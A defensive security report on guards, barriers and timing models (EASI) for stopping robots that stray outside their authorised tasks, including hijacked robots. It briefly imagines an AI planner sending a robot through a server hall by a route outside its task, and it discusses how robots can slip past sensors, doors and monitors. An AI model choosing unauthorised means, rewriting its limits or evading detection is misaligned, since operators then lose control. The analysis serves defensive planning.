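# Guards and physical containment as the last defence against robots operating outside their authorised tasks

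## Robots in restricted places and the defences around them

Physical security means keeping people and machines out of places they are not permitted to be, and stopping them if they get in. It has long relied on fences, locks, alarms and guards. For most of its history the intruders were people, but robots now patrol data centres, inspect industrial plant, and carry parcels and meals through streets and factory grounds. Occasionally one ends up where it should not be, like the delivery robot that turned up at a police scene in Arizona. Software should prevent this, and remote supervisors should catch what the software misses. Guards and physical barriers are the last line of defence if both fail.

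A restricted area is a place that only approved people and machines may enter. The operator is the company or person that runs a robot and can send it commands, and the guard force is the people on site who answer alarms and stop intruders. Physical security planners ask whether someone will notice an intruder early enough, and whether distance and doors will then delay it long enough, for the guards to arrive in time. They developed this question for human intruders. Unlike a human, a robot does not tire and will not be scared off by shouting, but its battery runs down and a flight of stairs may stop it.

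### Authorisation and how a robot leaves it

A robot's authorisation is the set of tasks, places and times that its owner and the site have permitted. A robot can therefore be outside its authorisation even in a place it is allowed to enter. For example, a patrol robot permitted to walk a loading yard at night is outside its authorisation if it walks the yard at noon, or if it opens cabinets there at night.

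The simplest reason for a robot to leave its authorised area is a fault or a wrong map. Knightscope, an American maker of security robots, begins each installation of its K5 patrol robot with a training run of about half an hour, in which the robot maps the site. Operators can then edit the map and add exclusion areas, as eWeek's *New Robots Designed to Patrol Routes Security Guards Shun* describes. If someone forgets to add one of those areas, the robot can drive into it even when all its components are working.

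A person can also misuse a robot that works properly. That person may be an employee who uses their login for private purposes, or an outside attacker. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies relevant to the security of humanoid (human-shaped) robots and classified 39 kinds of attack and 35 defences. Some attacks inject commands into the software that passes messages between a robot's parts. Others alter the traffic between robot and controller, or send false echoes to its lidar, the laser scanner it uses to measure distances. The reviewers knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid when they wrote, so much of this research consists of demonstrations. Weaknesses do not seem rare, though. In one project they cite, testers acting as attackers found 114 security issues across 15 robot platforms.

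The last way a robot can leave its authorised task involves neither a fault nor an attacker. Suppose an AI system plans the robot's steps towards a goal, such as photographing a gauge. The usual corridor is blocked, so the system sends the robot through a side door and across a server hall. The robot takes the photograph, but the AI has chosen a means outside the task. This is more likely to be possible when the owner gives the robot only a goal than when it replays a recorded route, which leaves it almost nothing to choose.

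A guard standing a few metres from a four-legged robot in the wrong corridor cannot tell from its gait whether its map is out of date, a stranger is steering it or its planning software has found a short cut. Logs and command records could help identify the cause, but the operator who holds them may be in another state. Asylon Robotics, which sells patrols by a robot dog called DroneDog, runs 300 to 350 missions a day from a centre outside Philadelphia, according to ASIS International's *Lessons Learned from Letting the DroneDogs Out*. The guard can telephone the operator, but a robot that has misjudged its position will also report the wrong position, so the operator's screen may show it where it belongs. An attacker who controls the messages could produce the same picture on purpose. The causes can also overlap, since a robot attacked with false lidar echoes behaves as if it had a fault.

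The list of permitted tasks also changes. During a robot's first 60 days at a site, Asylon meets the client to adjust the robot's tasks, and clients add jobs such as reading a gauge or checking a car park. A guard's knowledge of what the robot may do can therefore be out of date within about two months.

The cause of a robot's intrusion matters during the incident as well as in the later inquiry, because it determines which remedies work. A robot with a bad map will probably park if its operator orders it to, but the same order may never reach a hijacked robot. The guard has to act before anyone knows the cause, so the most valuable measures at this stage are those that work whatever the cause.

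### The machines a guard may meet

Wheeled robots are the most familiar. Starship, a delivery company that operates in eight countries, runs small robots that travel mainly on pavements at about walking pace. The K5 is a cone-shaped robot that weighs about 190 kg and stands over 1.6 m tall. Donaldson, in *Knightscope K5 robot*, describes it as a deliberate, visible deterrent. The American delivery company DoorDash has built a faster robot, Dot, which uses roads and cycle lanes as well as pavements. Dot reportedly weighs 350 pounds (Fortune, 2025), has a top speed of 20 mph (DoorDash, 2025) and runs for more than six hours (DoorDash, *Meet Dot*).

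The four-legged robots that matter most here are Spot, from Boston Dynamics, and the heavier Vision 60, from Ghost Robotics. The figures below for both come from their manufacturers' documents, *Spot Specifications* and *Versatility in Motion*.

| Robot | Mass | Top speed | Running time on one charge | Stairs and doors | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starship delivery robot | 38 kg empty | 1.8 m/s | no figure | pavements and road crossings | Starship |
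| Knightscope K5 | 190 kg | 1.3 m/s | no figure | smooth ground and ramps up to 20% | Donaldson |
| DoorDash Dot | 159 kg | 8.9 m/s | over 6 hours | fits through doorways | DoorDash, Fortune |
| Spot | 34 kg | 1.6 m/s | 90 minutes, or 60 when powering payloads | climbs stairs; opens doors if it has an arm | Boston Dynamics |
| Vision 60 | 51 kg | 2.4 m/s | 3.15 hours at a slow walk | climbs stairs; opens doors if it has an arm | Ghost Robotics |

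These are manufacturers' figures for favourable conditions, and payload and terrain will lower some of them, so they allow only rough comparisons. A guard can outrun everything in the table except Dot. Dot at full speed is also the only one that is plainly dangerous to stand in front of. Its kinetic energy is about 6,300 joules, roughly 150 times that of Spot at a full walk and about twice that of an 80 kg cyclist at the same speed as Dot. DoorDash limits Dot to walking speed on pavements, but that limit depends on where the robot is and what it is doing, and its motors can reach 20 mph anywhere.

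Waiting for a robot's battery to run out is a poor way to stop it. The Vision 60 robot can cover about 10 km on a charge, or stand for 21 hours with its sensors and radio on. Turning it over may not stop it either, because its maker says it can operate upside down.

Stairs and doors hold back fewer robots once robots have legs and arms. Boston Dynamics' *About Spot* gives a maximum step of 300 mm and says Spot can climb stairs built to American codes, where a K5 needs a ramp. Doors used to be the harder obstacle. Boston Dynamics' *Arm Door Command* describes a procedure in which a user marks the handle and the hinge on the robot's camera image, and Spot then grasps the handle, opens the door and walks through. The Decoder reports a later version in which Spot opens doors by itself during a mission. Ghost Robotics (2025) announced an arm for Vision 60 in December and listed door-opening first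 among its uses. A closed door with an ordinary handle therefore stops a K5 or a Spot without an arm, but it may not stop the same Spot once it has been fitted with one. Dot is narrow enough to pass through a doorway, according to Transport Topics' *DoorDash Unveils Delivery Robot in Hardware Debut*, but somebody else has to open the door.

Humanoids are meant to fit buildings better than any other robot, since they are shaped to use the stairs, handles and tools that people use. But some can't climb stairs, including the social robot Pepper, which rolls on a wheeled base and is one of three humanoids that Surve and colleagues assessed for security. Their scores for the three ranged from 39.9% to 79.5% on a scale of their own, so a guard can infer little from the name "humanoid" about how easily an outsider could take one over. Drones can fly over fences, but a closed door usually stops them,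 and a small battery-powered one seldom stays up for an hour.

### Robots already inside the fence

Many robots already work inside restricted sites, where a perimeter cannot keep them out. Data centres, the large buildings full of servers that run AI and other online services, have become keen buyers of four-legged patrol robots. Angelo (2026), in *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece...*, prices a Spot at $175,000 to $300,000. Vision 60 starts at $165,000, according to Jacobs in *Data centers are turning to $200,000 robot dogs to guard the facilities*; its maker said a "handful" of data centres use it, mainly for the outer perimeter. Novva, a data-centre company in Utah, has a team of Spots that check equipment and report anomalies to staff at a site of 1.5 million square feet. Utah Business' *This robot dog can patrol your data center* puts the campus at 100 acres, and its size explains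 much of the robots' appeal.

Robots also appeal to buyers because they can save on wages. eWeek's *Meet the $300K Robot Dogs Guarding Massive Data Centers* quotes an interview in which Michael Subhan, chief growth officer at Ghost Robotics, said that a guard costs about $150,000 a year, so a site can replace two guards at $300,000 with one guard and a robot. At that rate a $165,000 machine pays for itself in 13 months and a $300,000 one in two years, before maintenance and the pay of whoever watches the video. Subhan's company sells the robots, so a buyer should check his figures. For containment, the swap matters because it adds a robot to the site and removes one of the two guards who could stop it. In Jacobs's account, Subhan said that the company does not mean to replace guards. Some buyers use robots to fill posts that are already empty, but those robots still work where a guard is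 missing. Asylon's largest customer, for example, budgets for about a million guard hours and leaves about a quarter of them uncovered.

Other kinds of site have let robots in too. The logistics company GXO uses two DroneDogs and a drone to check a warehouse's doors and gates. Managers at the German chemical and pharmaceutical companies Bayer and Merck KGaA recommend Starship's delivery robots on the company's own page, and one praises them for saving trips between plants.

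A robot with permission to be on site therefore resembles an insider, such as an employee who abuses a valid badge, more than a burglar, because its presence alone is not suspicious. It may carry a map of the place and have a way through some of the doors, and the staff are used to seeing it. Asylon encourages this familiarity. Its clients hold competitions to name the robot, and the company sets up a table in the cafeteria where employees can meet it. That is sensible if the worry is that people will feel spied upon, but it also teaches several hundred people not to report a robot dog in the corridor. Somebody has to notice that the robot is out at the wrong hour or at the wrong door, and to do that they must know what it is authorised to do.

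A hijacked robot is only partly comparable to a human insider. An insider has to form an intention and keep it hidden, often for weeks, and colleagues may notice. A hijacked robot works normally until someone takes it over, so colleagues have no such period in which to notice a threat.

### The layers and what makes them independent

A straying robot usually meets the defences in a fixed order. The first is the set of limits its software places on its task. Vision 60, for instance, can run missions that its owner has scripted or recorded in advance. The second is the geofence, a software boundary that the robot should not cross, such as the exclusion areas on a K5's map. The third is remote supervision. Starship has a remote assistant constantly monitoring its robots, DoorDash's operators can step in when Dot meets a problem and can call on a local team, and Knightscope's customers can use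 a web page to tell a K5 to park itself. The last two defences are physical, a door and then a guard.

Five layers sound like plenty. Whether they are depends on how they fail. For any two of them, A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed).

Layer B is independent of layer A if B is no more likely than usual to fail when A has failed, that is, if whatever defeated A has not affected B. For example, if each of five independent layers fails one time in ten (an invented figure), all five fail together one time in 100,000. If the first three instead share a single cause of failure that occurs one time in ten, all five fail together one time in 1,000, which is a hundred times more often with the same equipment.

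That grouping of the first three is realistic. Task limits and the geofence commonly run on the robot's own computer and rely on its estimate of where it is, so one wrong map defeats both. Supervisors depend largely on the robot's cameras and position reports, sent over a radio link that can drop. Knightscope's engineers had counted on round-the-clock coverage from the mobile networks but, Donaldson reports, met unexpected outages even in big cities. An attacker with full control of the robot controls the task limits, the geofence and the video feed. Surve and colleagues found that few studies look at attacks that cross from one subsystem to another, although a robot's parts are so closely connected that harm in one can cascade. One of their remedies is to put hard limits at the control level, near the motors. This would help most against an AI planner that picks a bad route, because the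 controller would block a route into the server hall, provided that the planner cannot rewrite the controller's settings.

A locked door is a different kind of defence because it does not depend on the robot's map and holds during a network outage. It loses that independence as soon as the site gives the robot a pass or connects the lock to the network that carries the robot's orders.

Guards should be the most independent layer of defence, but their independence depends on how they learn that a robot has strayed. Knightscope's *The Autonomous Security Force* offers customers machines, remote analysts and on-site guards as one system under one contract, with software that filters out the 90% of alerts it classes as noise before anyone sees them. This may work well for catching trespassers, but it has an obvious weakness against a stray K5 robot, because the robot is itself one of the sensors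 and the company that runs it would also have to raise the alarm.

An incident at a Californian utility yard shows how guards can benefit from depending on a robot for information. On 24 December 2023, a DroneDog came round a container and encountered a woman who had cut through the fence with bolt cutters. She threw rocks at it and then tried to push it over, but it stayed upright. An operator watching the video alerted the guards on site, and she fled without the copper cable she had come for. The guards learned of her through the robot's camera, radio link and operator. Had the DroneDog itself been the intruder, they could not have relied on these and would have needed another way to detect it, such as a fixed camera, a door contact or a person in the yard who thought it looked wrong.

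## Timing models and guard exercises

Security engineers predict whether guards will interrupt an intruder by comparing the delay that remains after detection with the response time, which is how long the guards need after the alarm to gather and get in the intruder's way. The guards interrupt the intruder if the remaining delay is longer than the response time.

A barrier gives guards more time to respond only if it delays the intruder after he has been detected. If a fence takes a minute to cross but has no sensor, the guards spend that minute unaware of him. *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, an American military handbook on secure buildings, therefore starts its timeline at the first point where a sensor can detect the intruder, which may be well inside the fence. In its example of an industrial building surrounded by an alarmed fence, guards have about two minutes from the alarm to catch the intruder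 outside the building, and about six to catch him before he reaches the sensitive material.

"Delay after detection" is also the first design principle in *PPS Design* (2025), a set of training slides from the US National Nuclear Security Administration on protecting research reactors. The next is "balanced delay", meaning that every way through a layer should take an intruder about the same time. Robots upset that balance because a plain brick wall stops a delivery robot for good, while the door beside it may open in seconds if the robot carries a pass.

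### The EASI model

Much of the theory of physical protection comes from Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), short for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption, let engineers use a pocket calculator to work out the probability that guards would interrupt an adversary in time. A year later, *EASI Program Improvements for HP-67 and TI-59 Calculators* (Bennett and Sasser, 1978) provided better programs and the full derivation. Mary Lynn Garcia's standard textbook on the design of physical protection systems includes the derivation in an appendix, *EASI Model*. The American defence building criteria *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006) refer designers to her book for delay times.

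For a path with one sensor, the formula is

P(interruption) = P(detection) × P(communication) × Φ((mean delay left − mean response time) / √(sum of variances)).

P(detection) is the chance that the sensor registers the intruder and someone confirms the alarm. P(communication) is the chance that the message reaches the guards. The last factor is the chance that, once they have the message, the guards arrive before the intruder finishes. Its numerator is their average margin in seconds, and its denominator is the standard deviation of that margin, which is the square root of the summed variances of the response time and of each task the intruder still has to perform. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts this ratio into a probability, which is 0.5 for a margin of zero, 0.84 for one standard deviation in the guards' favour and 0.98 for two.

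This exposes a weakness in the military handbook, which advises that the total delay should equal the guards' response time. If the two averages are equal, the guards arrive too late in half the cases where an alarm is raised, and they also fail when an alarm is missed. A site needs a margin, and the more the times vary, the larger the margin has to be. Robinson, Wyss and Hendrickson, also at Sandia, criticise the traditional habit of adding up task times with little regard for uncertainty or for how people become less efficient over a series of tasks. Their point about efficiency applies less to robots, which do not tire.

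With several sensors, the calculation adds up, for each sensor along the path, the chance that it is the first to raise the alarm and that the guards then arrive in time. In Bennett and Sasser's example, which shows how much a sensor's position matters, a saboteur crosses a fence, open ground with a camera, a locked outer door, a corridor and a locked inner door. The camera has a 0.3 chance of detecting him, and the sensor on each door has a 0.97 chance. The guards need four minutes on average, and an alarm message gets through nine times in ten.

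Together the three sensors detect the saboteur more than 99.9% of the time, yet the probability of interruption is only 0.35. Most of that probability comes from the camera, which has only a 0.3 chance of detecting him but does so when 7.6 minutes of his work remain. At the outer door sensor 3.6 minutes remain, which is usually slightly too little for guards to reach him in time, and at the inner one only six seconds remain. Raising the camera's chance of detection to 0.8 would raise the probability of interruption to 0.75, while perfect door sensors would barely change it.

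The critical detection point is the last place where an alarm still leaves the guards enough time to respond. An alarm beyond it mainly helps the later inquiry. The point moves when other parts of the system change. *Path Analysis* (2011), a Sandia National Laboratories course exercise with answers, demonstrates this for an attack on plutonium at a reactor site. With a mean response time of 146 seconds, the critical detection point is the run towards the reactor building, and the probability of interruption is 0.54. If the guards cut their response time to 90 seconds, the point moves inwards to the building's vehicle doors and the probability rises to 0.88. Adding two minutes of delay at the plutonium itself moves the point to the last door and raises the probability to 0.99. Then adding a vibration sensor to the fence leaves the probability at 0.99, because the sensors further in already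 give enough warning.

Bennett and Sasser's formula is also flawed because it gives each sensor's alarm a separate chance of getting through. When they cut the response time in their example to two minutes, the probability of interruption comes out at 0.91, although the chance that a message gets through is only 0.90. On a real site, one dead radio channel or one attacker on the network could silence every alarm, so the probability of interruption would be at most 0.90. An attacker who has hijacked a robot through the site's network is well placed to silence the alarms.

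EASI stops when the guards arrive. Overall effectiveness is

P(effectiveness) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation),

where neutralisation means that the guards who have arrived actually stop the intruder. Bennett and Sasser assume a force strong enough at least to hold up the intruder until help comes, and they leave its size to other methods. Against a robot, that assumption needs checking. A single guard who steps in front of a 190 kg K5 has interrupted it in EASI's terms, but he may have no means of stopping it. If guards who arrive in time stop a certain robot seven times in ten (an invented figure), a probability of interruption of 0.85 shrinks to an effectiveness of about 0.6. For the same reason, if it takes two guards to hold a robot, the response time runs until the second guard arrives.

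### A person and a robot on the same path

Suppose an intruder must cross an alarmed fence, 150 m of open ground, a door and 60 m of corridor to reach a server hall. The guards' mean response time is 120 seconds, and every standard deviation is 30% of its mean. The fence sensor has a 0.9 chance of detecting the intruder, and the alarm has a 0.95 chance of reaching the guards. These numbers are illustrative.

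A person moving at 2 m/s needs 75 seconds to cross the open ground, 60 to force the door and 30 to get through the corridor, or 165 seconds in all. This leaves the guards an average margin of 45 seconds. The standard deviations of the three tasks and the guards' response are 22.5, 18, 9 and 36 seconds, which combine to about 47 seconds. The margin is therefore 0.96 standard deviations, which gives a Φ of 0.83. Multiplying this by 0.9 and 0.95 gives 0.71. The same calculation gives the following results for other intruders.

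| Intruder | Speed | Time at the door | Total delay after the alarm | P(interruption) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who forces the door | 2 m/s | 60 s | 165 s | 0.71 |
| Person or robot with a working pass | 2 m/s | 5 s | 110 s | 0.35 |
| Fast robot that has to force the door | 5 m/s | 60 s | 102 s | 0.28 |
| Fast robot with a working pass | 5 m/s | 5 s | 47 s | 0.02 |
| Fast robot at a door that holds it | 5 m/s | 300 s | 342 s | 0.85 |

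On its own, speed helps the intruder slightly more than the pass does, saving 63 seconds rather than 55. The door still matters more for the defence, because a site can choose its doors but not the speed of somebody else's robot. A door that holds for 300 seconds also makes speed almost irrelevant, since even a robot that covered the distance instantly would face a 0.83 chance of interruption. A slow robot does not make up for a bad door in the same way, as shown by the 0.35 chance in the second row. The door has to hold the fast robot for about 130 seconds to bring the chance of interruption back to the 0.71 of the person on foot.

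The critical detection point for the person is in the open ground, 60 m short of the door. For the fast robot with a pass, detection anywhere on the site is too late, and guards would need the alarm while the robot was still 365 m outside the fence. If the door holds the robot for 300 seconds, the point moves to the door, and the alarm can come more than three minutes after the robot gets there and still leave enough time for the average response.

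5 m/s is fast for the robots that guards may meet today. Of those compared earlier, only Dot is faster, and it needs somebody else to open the door. A Spot with a working pass, walking at 1.6 m/s, gives 0.54 in this example. A K5 with a working pass gives 0.70, about the same as the person who forces the door, because its slow pace offsets the time it saves at the door. For most present-day robots, withdrawing the pass at night is likely to help more than preparing for fast robots.

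A stronger door cannot raise the chance that guards reach the intruder in time above 0.855, which is the chance of detection (0.9) multiplied by the chance that the alarm reaches the guards (0.95). About one time in seven, the guards never hear of the intruder. Once the door holds long enough for guards to arrive, further money is better spent on a second sensor or a second way to send the alarm.

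All of this assumes that guards are on the site. Sandia National Laboratories' *Evaluating the Physical Protection System Design* (2010) reports that most countries with nuclear facilities post guards there but rely on an outside agency as the main response to an attack. If the people able to stop the robot need ten minutes to arrive instead of two, the probability that they arrive in time is only 0.09, even with the door that holds for 300 seconds.

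### When the robot starts inside the fence

A patrol robot that already works in the yard does not set off the fence alarm, and nobody objects to it crossing the open ground. Guards could first detect a problem when it tries a door it has no permission to use, so the time it takes to cross the 150 m of open ground gives them no extra time to respond. When it tries the door, 17 seconds remain for a fast robot with a pass, and the probability of interruption in the example falls to 0.002.

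A strong door makes up most of the loss if the alarm sounds when the robot starts to force the door. One that holds for 300 seconds then gives a result of 0.83. Many simple door contacts register only that the door has opened, so the 300 seconds pass before the alarm sounds. That leaves guards only the 12 seconds the robot spends in the corridor, and the result is about 0.001 however strong the door is. A camera or motion sensor covering the outside of the door may therefore help more than a better lock.

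A robot whose authorised patrol includes the corridor is already past the door, so the door contributes nothing. The barrier that delays the robot has to be between the corridor and the target, such as a locked cage around the servers. In the example, a cage that delays the robot for about 183 seconds and triggers an alarm when the robot first touches it brings the probability back to 0.71.

The detection figure of 0.9 is also generous for a robot that staff are used to seeing. If someone recognises the problem only three times in ten (another invented figure), the result for the strong outer door falls from 0.83 to 0.28.

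Some of EASI's other assumptions also fit robots poorly. Bennett and Sasser wrote about resolute thieves and saboteurs, who have a target and a last task. A robot with a wrong map has no target, so the planner has to decide which places it must not reach and measure the delay to each. EASI also uses a normal distribution for the time at a door. A person with a crowbar may need 40 seconds or 80, but a robot is more likely to open the door almost at once or never, depending on whether its pass works or its arm fits the handle. If each happens half the time, the example gives about 0.44 for the fast robot, which averages a case the guards nearly always lose with one they nearly always win. Testing which case applies to a site's own doors is more informative than entering an average into the formula.

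In Sandia's course material, a thief's escape counts as delay because the guards can still catch him on the way out. On the path that students analyse, the run to the edge of the site with stolen fuel rods takes 140 of the 260 seconds after the critical detection point. A robot that sends pictures over a radio link has finished once its camera has a clear view, so the guards lose the escape time, and catching the robot afterwards does not retrieve the pictures it has sent.

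Finally, EASI analyses one path at a time. Sandia National Laboratories' *Multipath Very-Simplified Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption v. 2.1*, a training program, searches a diagram of the site for the path with the lowest probability of interruption. The weakest path for a robot may not be the weakest for a person. A K5 could not use a window that a person can smash, but an automatic goods door that opens for any approaching vehicle might let it in at once.

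### How guard forces are tested

The probabilities in a timing model are only as accurate as the times and detection rates used to calculate them, and a good result for interruption does not show whether the guards can fight. American regulators therefore test interruption and fighting ability together in force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks a nuclear site and the site's guards try to stop it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has run these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). It suspended them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and introduced a redesigned programme in November 2004.

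Each plant undergoes a mock attack once every three years. A staff paper from the NRC describes the procedure, which takes two weeks on site. In the first week, inspectors tour the plant, study the written defence plan and play through attacks on a tabletop model of the site. They look for weaknesses and write scenarios to test them, with advice from active-duty members of the US Special Operations Command. The mock adversaries then have two weeks to plan and rehearse, and the plant's owner can object to details it considers unrealistic. In the second on-site week, the attack takes place with blank ammunition and laser equipment that registers hits, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant.

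The attackers must stay within the design basis threat, the regulator's description of the numbers, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defeat. They win if they simulate destroying a complete target set, which is enough equipment to seriously damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. The exercise therefore measures interruption and neutralisation together, the combined result that the product of the two probabilities is supposed to predict.

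The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives the latest published results, for 2025. Inspectors visited 17 power plants and one nuclear fuel facility and ran 33 exercises. The guards' defence was effective in 30 of them, ineffective in two and marginal in one, where the attackers got part of the target set but the guards stopped them from getting all of it. Bad weather cancelled two more exercises and a lapse in government funding cancelled a third. Between zero and two exercises a year were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, for a total of eight. The NRC (2026) told Congress in its covering letter that when inspectors find a weakness, the plant has to compensate for it until repairs are made, for example with extra armed guards.

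Two failures in 33 exercises is a good record, but the sample is small. Even if the exercises were independent trials, the results would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 1% to 20%. The guards also know when the attack is coming. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear inSecurity*, which discusses an earlier set of 65 exercises with one clear win for the attackers, notes that the NRC gave the owner more than a month's warning. Guards who expect an attack this week will respond faster than guards on an ordinary night shift, so the published results are closer to guards' best performance than to their average.

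These results carry over poorly to most places where robots work. A nuclear plant has armed guards on site, a written plan that they rehearse and layers of barriers built to match it. A warehouse or a data centre may have one guard and a telephone. The method does carry over, and so does the finding that exercises reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in the plans. NRC staff write that this still happens after many earlier rounds of exercises at the same plants. Some exercises led to advice on how guards should move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another. Guards surrounding a knee-high robot would also face that risk.

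Under one grading rule, the result of an exercise can count as indeterminate if the guards defeat the attackers with methods that the site's plan and training did not anticipate. This rule would cause trouble in an exercise with a robot. If a guard stopped the robot by throwing a tarpaulin over its cameras, the exercise might produce no valid result unless the site's procedures already included that method.

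*Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records the Commission's April 2026 decision to change the programme. Until 2028, the NRC will still lead one exercise per inspection, down from the two it planned in 2025, and the owners will have a larger part in writing the scenarios. After that, NRC inspectors will only observe an exercise that the plant conducts itself. The Commission also approved describing outcomes in terms of learning and correcting weaknesses, so the yearly count of ineffective exercises may not continue in its present form. The staff's proposal would cut the annual inspection hours for these exercises from 287 to between 149 and 170, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*.

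The NRC defends the change in its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*, saying that 25 years of experience allow it to reach the same goals with about half the resources. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, compares the future exercises to professional wrestling and objects in the group's *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) that plant managers will be testing themselves.

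The NRC staff paper gives that objection some support. It lists three safeguards against conflicts of interest: an independent mock adversary force, standard laser equipment and scenarios that the NRC writes. None of them applies when a plant runs its own exercise. Still, the present arrangement is less independent than it sounds. The nuclear industry's trade association manages one of the two adversary forces and two power companies manage the other, though inspectors oversee both.

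The timing of the change is awkward because the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would replace many detailed security requirements with performance criteria. A plant would have more freedom in how it protects itself, but would rely more on performance tests to show that its methods work.

### Robots in exercises and simulations

There is no known published exercise in which a ground robot played the intruder against guards at a fixed site. The NRC's report to Congress for 2025 does not mention robots, but the NRC keeps the details of its scenarios secret, so its exercises may have included one. The closest published cases involve military troops in the field.

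In September 2021, a mock enemy unit at the US Army's training centre at Fort Polk, Louisiana, used ground robots for the first time (Trevithick, 2021, *'Enemy' Unmanned Ground Vehicles Are Now Facing-Off Against Army Soldiers In Training*). The unit had two eight-wheeled vehicles of about one and a half tons, each with a machine gun and an anti-tank missile launcher. People controlled the weapons and sensors remotely. The robots helped the unit keep helicopters off possible landing zones and blocked an important road junction for 36 hours. They ran on battery power there for long hours, giving off little heat for the other side's sensors to detect.

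A robot can wait beside a door at a guarded site without getting cold, hungry or nervous, as a human intruder would over a day, and a Vision 60 can stand there for 21 hours. In the timing model, waiting carries no penalty for the robot as long as nobody detects it, and at some point an employee may open the door. Regular patrols that check every parked robot against a list would therefore address a weakness that stronger doors do not.

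*Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (C4ISRNET, 2026) reports that surprise was the robots' main advantage in a NATO exercise in Latvia in May 2026. The opposing force had wheeled robots, while the defenders relied only on aerial drones. The Latvian officer who led the opposing force called the robots "force multipliers". His view is one commander's testimony, and a forest offers more cover than a car park, but the account suggests that defenders who prepare for one kind of machine can miss another.

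American units have also practised attacks in which robots go first. Breaking Defense (2026) describes an exercise at Fort Polk that spring in which drones and ground vehicles broke through mock defences while soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division stood back. The U.S. Army's *From manned breach to robotic maneuver* describes an Army Reserve assessment in Michigan that compared a company of human combat engineers with a formation equipped with robots. These exercises tested whether robots can get through obstacles that soldiers built to stop an army. A security planner would instead want to test an ordinary commercial robot against an ordinary door and two guards with radios. That would cost far less than the Fort Polk exercise, since a site that already has a patrol robot could have the operator steer it off its route one night and time the guards' response.

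Simulation can fill part of the gap. Unlike EASI, it lets intruders and guards take different routes and react to each other, and it lets an analyst repeat the attack thousands of times with different delays. Sandia National Laboratories' *US Domestic Small Modular Reactor Physical Protection System Analysis* (2022) modelled a hypothetical small nuclear plant in three dimensions, with sensors, barriers and guards, and simulated sabotage attacks on it by four to eight human adversaries. A study like this lets designers move a wall or a guard post before construction begins.

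Other work covers cyberattacks, which matter here because a robot can be hijacked. Gordon and Wyss (2005) compared two methods for working out how an attack on the computers that control locks and sensors changes the probabilities of detection, interruption and neutralisation. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026) describes an exercise, developed with Idaho National Laboratory, in which an attacker combines a cyberattack on a hypothetical plant's protection system with a physical assault. In principle, the attacker could carry out the assault with a robot controlled through the same network, and the players would then face a fast intruder and a loss of sensors at the same time.

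The virtual nuclear plant in *iFAN Ecosystem* (Do, Meece and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a place where someone could simulate guards responding to a stray robot. It combines robot operation, remote control by a person, cyberattacks and physical security testing, mainly so that developers can check robots before using them in a real plant. Researchers could also use it to send a robot off its route and measure how long simulated guards take to reach it. The most important inputs would still have to come from physical tests and trials with people. These include how long a given door holds a given robot and how often a guard who catches up with one manages to stop it.

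## Tests of detection: noticing a robot that should not be there

The timing models need a figure for the chance of detection, and for robots hardly anyone has measured it. Training slides from the National Nuclear Security Administration split that chance into two parts:

P(detection) = P(sensor alarm) × P(correct assessment).

Assessment means a person looks at the alarm and judges what caused it. In an invented example, a sensor registers 95% of stray robots, but the person at the screen recognises only 40% of those as stray. The chance of detection is then 38%, and even a perfect sensor would raise it only to 40%.

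Suppose a motion sensor in a corridor goes off at two in the morning. The alarm appears on a map in the control room, and a fixed camera shows the corridor in the seconds before and after it. The officer checks whether anything is there, whether it is harmless, and what it is. The officer can send a guard at once if it is an unknown man, but if it is the site's own patrol robot, the officer still has to find out whether it has permission to be there at that hour, which a sharper picture would not show. That takes an up-to-date list of the night's tasks or a call to the operator, and each minute on the telephone leaves guards less time to reach the robot.

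### Sensors designed for people

Sites test their sensors by imitating human intruders. *Intrusion Detection Systems and Subsystems* (Bowen, Sohinki and Potter, 2017), a manual for American nuclear sites, includes tests in which people walk, crawl or duck-walk through a sensor's field, climb the fence or simulate cutting it. The NRC likewise wants a detection zone too high and wide to jump across, and low enough to catch someone crawling beneath it. Nobody appears to have published how often any of these sensors detects a ground robot, so planners have to infer it from how each sensor works.

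Microwave sensors and ground radar should detect robots well, because they respond to moving objects that reflect radio waves, as a robot's metal parts do. One of the manual's tests uses an aluminium sphere to stand in for a crawling person, though the sphere arguably imitates a small robot better than it does a person.

Passive infrared sensors, the usual motion detectors in corridors and offices, are less dependable. They divide their view into zones and raise an alarm when the heat reaching them from a zone changes, as when a warm body crosses into it. The change is roughly proportional to the body's visible area multiplied by the temperature difference between its surface and the wall behind it. For illustration, if a person shows 0.6 m² at 8 °C above the wall and a robot dog shows 0.3 m² at 2 °C above it, the robot's signal is an eighth of the person's and may fall below the alarm threshold.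 Hot motors would strengthen the signal. Coming in from a freezing yard would too, because the sensors also respond to objects colder than the wall. A robot that had stood idle in the corridor for hours before moving would be the hardest to detect, because its surface would be close to the wall's temperature.

Security Magazine notes that the same sensors are used as request-to-exit devices, which unlock a door when someone approaches it from the inside. A robot warm enough to trigger one could leave a locked room without a pass, and the access system might treat this as an ordinary exit.

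Fence sensors detect the vibration or strain caused by climbing and cutting. A stray robot is more likely to come through a gate, or to be inside already, without touching the fence. Installers also turn down the sensitivity to prevent wind and small animals from setting off alarms, so a light robot that bumps into the mesh may go undetected.

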